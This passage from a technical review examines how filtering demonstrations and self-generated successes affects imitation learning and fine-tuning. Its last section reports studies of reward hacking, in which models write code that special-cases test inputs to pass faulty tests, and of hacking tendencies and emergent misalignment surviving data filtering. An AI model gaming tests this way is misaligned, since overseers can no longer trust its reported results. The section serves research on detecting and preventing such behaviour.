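Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%, and no filter beat that by more than chance could explain. The variety filter did badly when it kept 25% of them, partly because unusual demonstrations were often clumsy. Of the 75 it kept, 51 came from less skilled operators and two from the most skilled. Skill was not the only factor, because two other filters kept the same number from each skill group, yet their students scored 47.0% and 58.0%.

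Xu and colleagues also found that the testing method could make filtering appear to help. They first reported each student's best score during training, based on 50 attempts. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, and by this measure keeping the shortest 75% of demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested the same students at the end of training with 200 attempts, filtering lowered success from 80.5% to 79.5%.

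These results don't contradict Demo-SCORE, which Xu and colleagues did not test. Demo-SCORE's nut-task data was designed to include strategies that the robot copied badly, so the filter had those strategies to remove.

Two other studies show how filtering can damage the mixture of demonstrations that remains. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, found that simply keeping the examples with the greatest estimated benefit tended to select near-duplicates and left many situations uncovered. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, filtered each phase of a task by a different measure. This method was never the best of the three compared, and it was the worst on two of three tasks. One possible reason is that the remaining halves were incompatible, as in the pillar example.

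A good filter should also recognise two valid strategies as equally acceptable. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) tests this with 20 demonstrations of lifting a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right handle and 20 with errors. Its method grouped the two valid grips together and separated them from the errors. Other ways of representing the demonstrations separated the two valid grips from each other as well as from the errors, so a filter that removes unusual groups could have discarded a valid grip.

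### Joining parts of different trajectories

Sometimes no complete demonstration is good, but parts of several would make a good one. *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* (Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) illustrates this with a maze. Some demonstrations start at A and pass through a junction, E, on the way to somewhere else. Others pass through E and reach the goal, D. No demonstration goes from A to D, so a filter for complete successes from A keeps nothing.

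Joining A to E and E to D is called stitching. A student that sees only its current position could stitch by accident, because at E it would sometimes copy the recordings that turn toward D. The lack of memory that caused crashes at the pillar is useful here.

Many offline reinforcement learning methods stitch deliberately by estimating the value of each action:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

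Here s is the current situation, a is an action, r is its immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows. Suppose reaching D earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns a reward. The step from E to D is then worth 1, so the step from A to E is also worth 1, even though nobody went from A to D. If the task involves chance, the method averages over the situations that might follow.

The filtered-policy formula also uses a value for each action, but calculates it as if the expert carried on as usual afterwards, which can favour the wrong route. Suppose only 10% of the recordings that reach E turn toward D, and another road from A leads to D through a gate that is open 30% of the time. The formula values the gate road at 0.3 and going to E at only 0.1, even though going to E is worth 1 if the next move is to turn toward D.

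Researchers often test stitching with a simulated four-legged robot walking through mazes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) compares its value-based method, IQL, with cloning the best 10% of trajectories, and *IDQL* (2023) extends the comparison. Each score below is an average over two datasets, on a scale where 100 is best.

| Method | Small mazes | Medium mazes | Large mazes |
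|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the best 10% | 56.5 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IQL | 74.9 | 70.6 | 43.6 |
| IDQL | 87.1 | 84.5 | 65.7 |

Filtered cloning almost stops working in the larger mazes. On simulated walking and hopping tasks, where the data includes good complete trajectories, Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine report that it does about as well as value-based methods. They also report that cloning did work well in the mazes when the student received a goal as an extra input. Choosing suitable intermediate goals lets cloning combine routes without estimating values.

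### When is estimating values worth the trouble?

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analysed the choice mathematically. For a task that pays at most 1 in total, they bound how far cloning falls short of the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}$$

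where H is the effective length of the task, S is the number of possible situations and N is the number of recorded steps. C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some situation and how often that pair appears in the data. It equals 1 when the data comes from the best policy.

Filtering can reduce C, but it also reduces N. With H = 50, S = 100, N = 50,000 and C = 1.02, the bound's two terms are 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. If a filter removes half the data and brings C down to 1, the terms become 0 and 0.2, so the bound falls to 0.2. If C was already 1, the same filter raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.2.

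Both terms grow in proportion to the task length, H. If the data covers the best policy's common actions well enough, a cautious value-based method's shortfall can grow only as √H, even when the data is noisy. Value estimates also help when only a few situations require precision, such as passing through a narrow doorway between open rooms. In the open rooms, the method can learn from the rewards that many actions are good enough.

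Experiments support this, provided the value-based method is carefully tuned. Kumar and colleagues compared cloning with CQL, a value-based method that gives low estimates to actions missing from the data. On expert demonstrations of 11 robot tasks, CQL without careful tuning did worse than cloning on nine. After tuning, it did better on eight and worse on two, including a large maze where cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time and CQL never did.

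Noisy data made a much greater difference. On three grasping tasks, policies cloned from expert demonstrations succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time. CQL policies succeeded 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% of the time when trained on the same amount of data from a noisier expert, including failed attempts that an outcome filter would have removed.

Another option is to stitch the data first and then clone it. *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that looks for a recorded situation from another trajectory that the agent could plausibly reach next and that has a higher estimated value. It then generates an action to connect the two. On mixed recordings made while three walking and hopping robots were being trained, stitching raised cloning's average score from 34.3 to 50.5, while IQL reached 70.9. The connecting actions are untested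 predictions, so a poor model of the environment could create demonstrations that don't work.

### Keeping single steps by their long-run value

Advantage-filtered cloning combines value estimates with a step filter. The advantage of an action is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where Q is the expected total reward if the student takes action a and then follows its current policy, and V is the expected total if it follows that policy from the start. A binary filter clones a step only if its advantage is positive. A softer version gives each step the weight exp(βA), where β controls how strongly the student prefers better steps.

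This differs from asking whether a step looks smooth or efficient. If the data contains no way back to the centre from the left of the pillar, steering left should get a low value, however good the step looks. But the filter doesn't consistently choose between two equally good routes. Both have an advantage near zero, so estimation errors may lead it to keep left at one step and right at the next, and a student that averages the two could still hit the pillar.

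*A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) tested how much bad data the method could handle. The hardest dataset contained 6.5 million steps from weak policies and none from good ones. Scores are out of 1,000.

| Simulated task | Plain cloning | Advantage filter | Advantage filter with prioritised sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 44 | 467 | 538 |
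| Reaching a target | 26 | 936 | 945 |
| Four-legged walking | 101 | 393 | 746 |

Prioritised sampling chooses steps with a high estimated advantage more often. This matters because the filter typically rejects more than half of the data, and sometimes 90%, which leaves few useful examples in each training batch. On another two-legged walking dataset, where expert steps were outnumbered almost 65 to 1, prioritised sampling raised the score from 502 to 828. But it can hurt when the data is already good. On the cleanest reaching dataset, it lowered the score from 451 to 137, although results varied widely between runs.

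The table probably overstates how much stitching took place. Grigsby and Qi sorted the data by each policy's average score, not by each trajectory's score. A policy that averages 300 on the reaching task may succeed completely in some attempts and fail in the rest, so the data could contain good trajectories that an ordinary filter would find.

### Using poor robot data to get back on course

Value estimates can also use data that nobody would want a robot to copy. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) combined a few expert demonstrations with failed attempts or with "play" data, in which a person moved objects around without trying to complete the task. Its method, RISE, gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every other step 0. An action in the play data therefore gains value if it leads toward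 a situation the experts knew how to handle.

Two trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same situation, so ordinary value-based methods could join them in only a few places. RISE lets the student use actions from situations whose camera images look similar, and penalises policies that change abruptly between nearby situations. This gives the student more actions to choose from, and it selects the best using the value estimates. The researchers tested the robots from a wider range of starting positions than the experts had demonstrated.

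| Task and extra data | Clone expert data only | Clone everything | Filter the extra data, then clone | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut, play | 18.7% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 50.7% |
| Assembling two pieces, play | 14.7% | 2.0% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| Same, with a piece tipped over | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 51.3% |
| Square nut, poor attempts | 8.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 56.0% |
| Real lampshade, play | 17.5% | 45.0% | 57.5% | 82.5% |
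| Real furniture leg, poor attempts | 25.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

The filter kept sections of the extra data that led into situations from the expert demonstrations. It usually beat both kinds of plain cloning, but RISE did better on all these tasks. The difference was largest with the tipped piece. The robot had to turn it upright and then move it into a position the expert could work from, and the two steps could come from different recordings.

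Widening was essential, because without it IDQL, the value-based method that RISE builds on, scored only 16.3% on the piece-assembly task with play data. But borrowing actions from similar situations is risky where small differences matter, and Huang and colleagues say that developers must know which parts of a task need precision. Even with widening, the poor data and the expert data sometimes had no useful overlap.

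### Strategies that later training can no longer find

Even a student that performs well after cloning may have lost actions that it needs in order to improve. Reinforcement learning cannot reward an action that the student never tries.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, define coverage by comparing the student's policy with the expert's. The student covers the expert's actions with parameter γ if, in every situation and for every action,

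$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s)$$

With a small γ, the student may need about 1/γ times as many tries as the expert to sample a given action. If γ can only be zero, the student never tries some of the expert's actions.

Suppose an expert uses a certain grip 20% of the time in some situation, and the data contains that situation ten times. The grip has an 11% chance of never appearing in the data. If it doesn't appear, cloning gives it a probability of zero, and later training cannot discover it. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some tasks this stops the student from ever matching the expert. Adding equal random noise everywhere would restore the missing actions, but it would also disturb the student in situations where the data already makes clear what to do.

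Posterior behavioural cloning adds variety only where the data leaves the expert's action uncertain. If a situation appears n times and an action appears k times among A possible actions, the method estimates the action's probability as (k + 1)/(n + A). With five possible actions and 10 appearances of the situation, the missing grip gets a probability of 1/15, or about 7%. With 1,000 appearances, the grip would get about 0.1%. The student's policy mixes a small amount of this estimate with ordinary cloning. For robots, whose actions are continuous, the researchers train many predictors on resampled versions of the data and add noise to the demonstrated actions where the predictors disagree.

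This was tested on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. For the later training, the robot attempted a task 2,000 times and learned to estimate the value of actions. It then chose the best of several actions its policy suggested.

| First stage of training | Success before later training | Success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 47.6% |
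| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5% | 63.4% |

A developer who tested only the cloned students would have seen little difference between the three methods, because the large gap appeared only after the later training. On a real robot arm that had to put toy corn in a pot, the later training raised successes from 3 to 5 in 20 attempts when it followed ordinary cloning, and from 7 to 13 when it followed posterior cloning.

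The benefit came mainly from having better actions to choose from. In a simulated lifting task, one policy collected the practice attempts and another suggested actions in the final test. With ordinary cloning in both roles, the robot succeeded 68.1% of the time. Success rose to 82.7% when the posterior policy replaced cloning only in the final test, and fell to 29.4% when it replaced cloning only in practice.

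Wagenmaker and colleagues did not test filtered demonstrations, but their formula suggests that the effect depends on what the filter removes. Thinning the data at random would leave more uncertainty, so posterior cloning would try more actions. But if a filter removed every right-hand route and left 1,000 left-hand ones, the predictors would all predict going left, even though the expert also went right. The method would then add almost no noise, and later training would have little chance of finding the right-hand route again.

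## What do repeated rounds of filtering do to a strategy?

One round of filtering usually makes a student only slightly different from its expert. In the earlier example with two methods for fixing a bug, it raised the better method's share from 30% to 39%. Developers therefore often repeat the process, training each new student on the previous one's successes. The gains accumulate over the rounds, but so do the losses, because once a student stops using a method, it produces no successful examples of that method to train the next student.

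### Searching for better actions or selecting better attempts

The original form of expert iteration doesn't select successful attempts at all. For the board game Hex, Anthony and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Let the student play against itself, and record positions from its games.
2. From each position, run a search that simulates thousands of continuations and concentrates on the moves that win most often.
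3. Train a new student to predict the search's preferences in every position.
4. Use the new student to guide the search, and repeat from step 1.

The search supplies a better move for every recorded position, including those the student reached by blundering. This method is close to DAgger, and one version of the algorithm becomes DAgger if the expert stops improving.

Anthony and colleagues trained one student to predict the single move the search chose and another to predict the share of simulations it gave each move. The two students predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games against the other. The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so the student can keep both. The search also tries every move at least once, so no move is dropped entirely.

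Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the same idea to chess, shogi and Go in a program called AlphaZero. Its neural network gives each move a probability p(a) and estimates the result of the game, v. The search uses both and returns the share of its visits to each move, π(a). When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training reduces

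$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The second term is behaviour cloning with the search as the expert, and it covers the loser's positions as well as the winner's. Random noise in the search keeps unusual moves in play. Starting from random moves, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours and lost none of its 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish. It also discovered the 12 most popular human openings for itself.

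Language-model versions mostly replace the search with repeated sampling. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a 6-billion-parameter model a few worked examples and had it write one solution to each problem. They kept the solutions with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and had the fine-tuned model attempt the problems again. On a test of common-sense questions, the final model scored 72.5%, almost matching a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

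ReST-EM, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) describe in *Beyond Human Data*, samples 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. It keeps at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the data. It too restarts from the original model in every round.

Neither method learns anything from a problem the model always fails, and STaR eventually stopped solving new problems. More sampling helps, but slowly, because a very hard problem needs many samples for each accepted solution (*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, 2025).

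As a remedy, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, asked for a solution that leads to it, and removed the hint from the training data. This adds solutions that the model would not have found alone. But in preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that it also produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

Search and selection carry different risks. In the two-method example, a search could try both methods many times from the same point, find that B works more often, and teach the student to use B 90% of the time. Selection would take several rounds to reach 90%. But according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves the policy only while its estimates of each position's value are accurate enough. If they undervalue a sound defensive move, the search will teach the student to avoid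 it wherever it appears.

Selection needs no such estimates, because every attempt it keeps has passed the final check. But it can only reuse what the student already does.

### How the shares change over many rounds

Each round of ReST-EM applies the earlier formula for the filtered policy to the latest student. For a single choice between methods, let p₀(a) be a method's initial share and q(a) its success rate. Every round multiplies the share by q(a) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After n rounds, with unlimited data,

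$$p_n(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,q(a)^n}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,q(b)^n}$$

In the two-method example, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 90%, so each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 1.5.

| Rounds | Share of A | Share of B | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 69% |
| 1 | 61% | 39% | 72% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 75% |
| 5 | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% | 89% |

Ten rounds of filtering raise the student's average success rate by 20 points, but they can also nearly eliminate its ability to fix any bugs that only A fixes. Suppose B always fails on one bug in ten, A always fixes those bugs, and the student can't recognise them in advance. At first, the student has a 70% chance of fixing such a bug in one attempt. After ten rounds, the chance is 4%, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is only about a third.

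The formula assumes that the success rates stay fixed, which is reasonable when failures depend on something the student can't see or control. If failures come only from the student's own later choices, an ideal student would succeed every time after one round, and further rounds would change nothing. Real students probably fall between these two cases.

Methods with similar success rates can coexist through many rounds of filtering. If two methods start with equal shares and succeed 90% and 88% of the time, the better one has only a 56% share after ten rounds.

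### Losing a good method by chance

With limited data, a student can lose a method purely by chance, even if it is just as good as the alternative. Suppose a student uses two equally reliable methods equally often, and the developer keeps four successes per round. If each new student copies the proportions in its data exactly, the chance that one method has disappeared is 12.5% after the first round, 50% after the third and 72% after the fifth.

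More data slows this loss of variety. If the developer keeps N independent successes per round, the probability that two attempts use different methods is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N each round. With N = 100, that is a drop of only 1% per round. A language model also carries methods over from one problem to another, so common methods are fairly safe. Methods that suit only a few unusual problems are most at risk.

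Restarting each round from the original model, as STaR and ReST-EM do, only partly protects against losing a method. The latest student still generates the training data, so training doesn't reinforce a method that is missing from that data. The method survives only if the original model had it and the new training is too light to erase it.

### Does the student solve fewer problems when it gets many tries?

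Researchers usually look for this narrowing with pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. A student that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@64 of nearly 100%. If training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, in one case using only its own correct answers. That case resembles RFT with many very short rounds, because the model kept generating new answers as training changed it. PPO and GRPO in the table are standard reinforcement learning methods that learn from both correct and wrong answers.

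| Training on the MATH problems | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct answers weighted at a tenth | 76.6% | 90.2% | 96.7% |

Training on correct answers alone raised the model's score by 10.9 points when it had one attempt, but lowered it by 5.7 points when it had 256. With four attempts, the trained model already scored below its untrained version.

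The evidence for ordinary RFT is weaker. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) tested a single round on programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. It compared ordinary sampling with two ways of eliciting different strategies. One asks the model to list several approaches, and the other, GROOT, asks it to draw a tree of possible decisions and choose different paths through it. The model then writes a solution using each approach, and the researchers leave the instruction out of the training data. The last column averages two other programming benchmarks.

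| Training data | Cobalt, pass@1 | Cobalt, pass@64 | Other benchmarks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 21.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct answers from 4 ordinary samples | 0.7% | 19.8% | 5.2% |
| Correct answers from 64 more random samples | 1.5% | 23.0% | 7.9% |
| Correct answers from 4 listed approaches | 4.1% | 30.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct answers from 4 GROOT approaches | 3.5% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
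| Wrong answers from 4 listed approaches | 3.3% | 29.1% | 14.8% |

Ordinary RFT lowered pass@64 on Cobalt by 2.1 points, but this is weak evidence of narrowing. Four ordinary samples per problem solved only 42 of the 1,833 training problems, so the student had at most 168 correct solutions to learn from. When the training solutions came from 64 samples per problem, drawn with more randomness, scores were slightly higher than with no training.

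Asking the model for different approaches helped far more than collecting extra ordinary samples. Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity can matter more than correctness, because even wrong answers from varied approaches made better training data than correct answers from ordinary sampling. But almost all of the model's answers to these problems were wrong, so the set of wrong answers was probably many times larger than the set of ordinary correct ones. The comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from that of more data. Among answers from varied approaches, correct ones still made better training data than wrong ones.

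With ReST-EM, by contrast, Singh and colleagues found that their fine-tuned PaLM 2-L model beat the original at every value of k they tested, although its lead was usually largest at k = 1. The cap on solutions per problem, the restarts from the original model and the small number of rounds may all have helped keep its solutions varied, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

Repeating the filtering had mixed results. On mathematics problems, the second and third rounds of ReST-EM scored 41.0% and 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem scored 40.3%. On programming problems, the second round lowered the test score even as the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because there were only 2,342 training problems.

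*Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) reports that a single model fine-tuned repeatedly on mathematics problems settled on a small range of responses. Training several copies of the model for different roles preserved variety, and Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% over five rounds. Selecting data for variety can also help. In *DIVE* (2025), a method that did so kept more variety than an ordinary self-improvement loop in every round, on all six measures tested.

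### Backtracking, checking and other search habits

A strategy for solving a hard problem often includes habits such as checking a result, going back after a dead end and setting a smaller goal first. Filtering by the final answer can make these habits more common or remove them, depending on how much they contribute to success and whether the student already has them.

In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on full records of a search, including dead ends and backtracking, were about 25 percentage points more accurate than models trained only on the best solutions. After further training with STaR or reinforcement learning, the models trained on full searches solved some problems that none of the search programs used to generate the data had solved.

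*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used the same game to study why some models improve more than others under identical reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B improved much more than Llama-3.2-3B. The Qwen model already checked its work and backtracked, while the Llama model rarely did. After fine-tuning on examples of these habits, the Llama model improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, provided they contained the habits. A filter that kept only correct answers could therefore have removed useful examples.

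Rewarding only correct answers can also weaken search habits. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that training on correct answers alone made a model's responses steadily shorter and less varied. Another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess the answer without working through the problem, which removes the search altogether. Length is only a rough guide to search habits, since a shorter response may just be less repetitive.

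Keeping only the shortest correct solution strengthens this pressure. Suppose a model answers directly half the time, with a 40% success rate, and otherwise writes a longer solution that includes a check, with an 80% success rate. The developer samples eight solutions to each problem.

| What the student imitates | Share of direct answers | Student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 50% | 60% |
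| All correct solutions | 33% | 67% |
| The shortest correct solution to each problem | 83% | 47% |

The ordinary filter favours checking because checking works more often. The shortest-solution filter picks a direct answer whenever one of the eight happens to be right, so the student learns to skip the check and performs worse than before. Further rounds would lower its performance more. This filter would do little harm if the longer solutions only repeated the same argument, as some experiments on pruning reasoning suggest.

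Developers can instead design the rounds to preserve repairs. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes three rounds of expert iteration for a model that writes a formal specification of a program, compiles it and repairs it up to eight times (16 in the last round). In one round, about 70% of the 2,268 accepted attempts needed at least one repair. The developers turned some of these into examples of repair and rewrote others as first attempts.

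### Learning from failures as well

Reinforcement learning can use the failures that RFT throws away, and Zhu and colleagues explain why this may preserve more strategies. Training on a correct answer makes its tokens more likely and all the alternatives less likely, including those that would also have worked. Training against a wrong answer makes its tokens less likely and the alternatives more likely, with the largest increases going to those that were already more likely.

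Suppose a model writes a correct recursive solution half the time and a correct loop the other half. Training it on one of the recursive solutions makes the correct loops less likely. If the model makes a mistake at some step, training against that mistake moves probability to the other options at that step without requiring a correct example of any of them.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training only on wrong answers raised pass@1 almost as much as PPO did and left pass@256 unchanged. The difference between training on wrong answers and training on correct ones was larger for Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long reasoning stage. They trained it without that stage to see whether it would recover abilities it already had. Training on wrong answers raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieved with long reasoning. Training on correct answers brought no improvement,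 because it reinforced the model's usual way of responding, which was not its best one.

Results differed for other models. Tang and colleagues found that training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on only correct or only wrong answers damaged its reasoning, while training on both improved it steadily. Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text when trained only on wrong answers, because lowering the probability of likely tokens also raised the probability of irrelevant ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Math had its best validation results when correct answers were given half the weight of wrong ones.

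A model also needs reasonable alternatives to move towards. In domains where the models already had strong skills, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that using only correct answers worked about as well as using only wrong ones, and either gave most of the benefit of using both. Where the models lacked strong skills, correct answers were more reliable. This fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation, since rejecting one bad answer helps little if the next most likely answer is also bad.

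Penalising a whole failed attempt can make the good steps in it less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that after single GRPO updates, some correct answers became less likely or barely more likely. This happened most with questions where the wrong answers were partly correct or had the right result in the wrong format. An agent that turns the page correctly and then buys the wrong lamp could lose the ability to turn the page this way.

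The advantage of learning from failures over filtering them out can also be small. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a simple method trained only on correct answers was competitive with PPO and GRPO, and that most of GRPO's advantage came from ignoring problems on which every answer was wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' results on MATH, training on correct answers trailed PPO by 2.5 points with one attempt and by 5.1 with 256. A developer who tested only single attempts might see little reason to use the wrong answers.

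### Filtering between stages of reinforcement learning

Some developers now combine the two approaches. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a Tencent model for robots and other physical agents that went through RFT between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage taught the model to reason at length. The developers then had it write four solutions to each question in a large set and kept those with correct answers and sound reasoning, as judged by another model. They also favoured questions on which the kept solutions agreed. This left about a million examples.

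They used these examples, together with questions answered without reasoning, to train a fresh copy of the model from before fine-tuning. They explain that continuing from the model trained with reinforcement learning would have carried over its narrow range of behaviour. After one such round, they used reinforcement learning to train two specialist models, one for tasks with graded scores and one for tasks scored mostly as right or wrong, and then merged the two.

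The fresh start probably helps preserve general abilities. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM's models did much better on a related programming benchmark with a fresh start than when they continued from the previous round. But it doesn't restore strategies missing from the million examples, which all came from the narrower model. Favouring questions with consistent answers may narrow the examples further by leaving out the hardest problems.

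Other developers run several rounds of RFT before reinforcement learning. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports two rounds for an agent that can keep reasoning while input arrives. On 200 test scenarios, one version's score in ordinary turn-by-turn conversation rose from 51.5% to 71.0% in the first round, then fell to 68.5% in the second. With continuously arriving input, its score fell from 69.5% to 68.5%, then rose to 74.5%. Only the first-round gain in ordinary conversation clearly exceeds the margin of error. The developers then trained a closely related model with reinforcement learning.

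Gurung and colleagues tested how the filtered data affects the reinforcement learning that follows, again with pass@64 on hard programming problems:

| Training before reinforcement learning | Cobalt, before → after | Other benchmarks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% → 29.3% | 5.2% → 11.4% |
| Ordinary RFT | 19.8% → 36.6% | 5.2% → 10.9% |
| RFT on listed approaches | 30.2% → 37.8% | 17.5% → 16.0% |
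| RFT on GROOT approaches | 30.5% → 39.0% | 15.5% → 18.0% |

On Cobalt, reinforcement learning closed most of the gap between students trained with ordinary RFT and those trained on more varied data. On the other two benchmarks, the students that started with more varied strategies kept a clear lead. But with the model Nemotron3-Nano-4B, every starting point led to a similar final score, and the varied data only made training faster.

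## Can filtering remove a strategy that nobody wants?

Repeated filtering can wipe out a useful method once it stops producing successes. Developers would like the same thing to happen to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a programming agent might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Developers can delete every demonstration that contains a hack and train on the rest, but in several experiments the unwanted behaviour survived this kind of filtering.

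### Honest solutions from a model told to cheat

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but the faulty test listed 20 as the expected answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct solution fails that test, and only code with a special case for those inputs can pass it.

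They built the training data in four steps:

1. Instruct the model to pass the tests even if it has to write special cases. With this instruction, it hacked in 28% of its attempts.
2. Sample ten solutions to each problem and select honest ones, using a language model as the judge.
3. Filter out any remaining hacks, then check many of the solutions by hand. The manual check found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 solutions.
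4. Delete the instruction to cheat, and fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the reasoning and code.

After retraining, the model hacked new problems of the same kind significantly more often. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the instruction left in place, though that model may have learned to hack mainly when told to. Training on the honest solutions with the instruction left in place reduced hacking.

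The filter had checked the solutions but not the reasoning that led to them. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In the three-number problem, the model considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, but then wrote the correct function.

A student that copied this data perfectly would think about cheating but never cheat. But a short round of training may change how often the student thinks about cheating more than it changes what the student does next. The invented figures below assume that a model cheats only after thinking about it.

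| | Considers hacking | Hacks after considering it | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to cheat | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| Its filtered solutions | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Student that seldom considers hacking, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Same student, after training | 39% | 30% | 12% |
| Student that often considers hacking, before training | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Same student, after training | 39% | 30% | 12% |

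Results with other students fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's filtered solutions made GPT-4o hack more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. All three still hacked more than when they were trained on the same solutions with the instruction left in.

One reader objected that the filter might also have removed the problems on which hacking comes naturally. On the remaining problems, talking about hacking without doing it might be about as close as a model could get, so the data would still push the student towards hacking. The researchers replied that sampling ten solutions usually gave them an honest one, even for problems with high hacking rates. If the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts is honest. This weakens the objection, but problems that the model almost always hacks would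 still tend to drop out.

The researchers did not train a student on the code without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly where the tendency came from. They did find the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where hacks could be identified without a judge. They doubt that this mechanism explains reward hacking in current leading models, because the effect depends on deleting an instruction that shaped the data. A follow-up, *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming*, reports less bad behaviour after the reverse change, in which the instructions discourage such behaviour more strongly during data collection than during training.

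### Retraining on the episodes without hacks

Developers probably train later models on the reasoning from earlier models' successful attempts. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that this could pass on one model's goals and values to the next, even if developers keep the data only because the answers are correct.

Anthropic researchers tested a similar possibility with a model that had learned to hack programming tasks through reinforcement learning. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports that learning to hack also made the model behave badly in unrelated tests, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the researchers trained a fresh model on only the episodes without hacks, it still showed some of this misalignment.

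They left two explanations open. The reasoning in the remaining episodes may still have reflected the first model's attitude to the tests, as it did in the GPT-4o-mini experiment. Or the episodes may have passed on the tendency through patterns that no reader would connect with hacking, an effect called subliminal learning.

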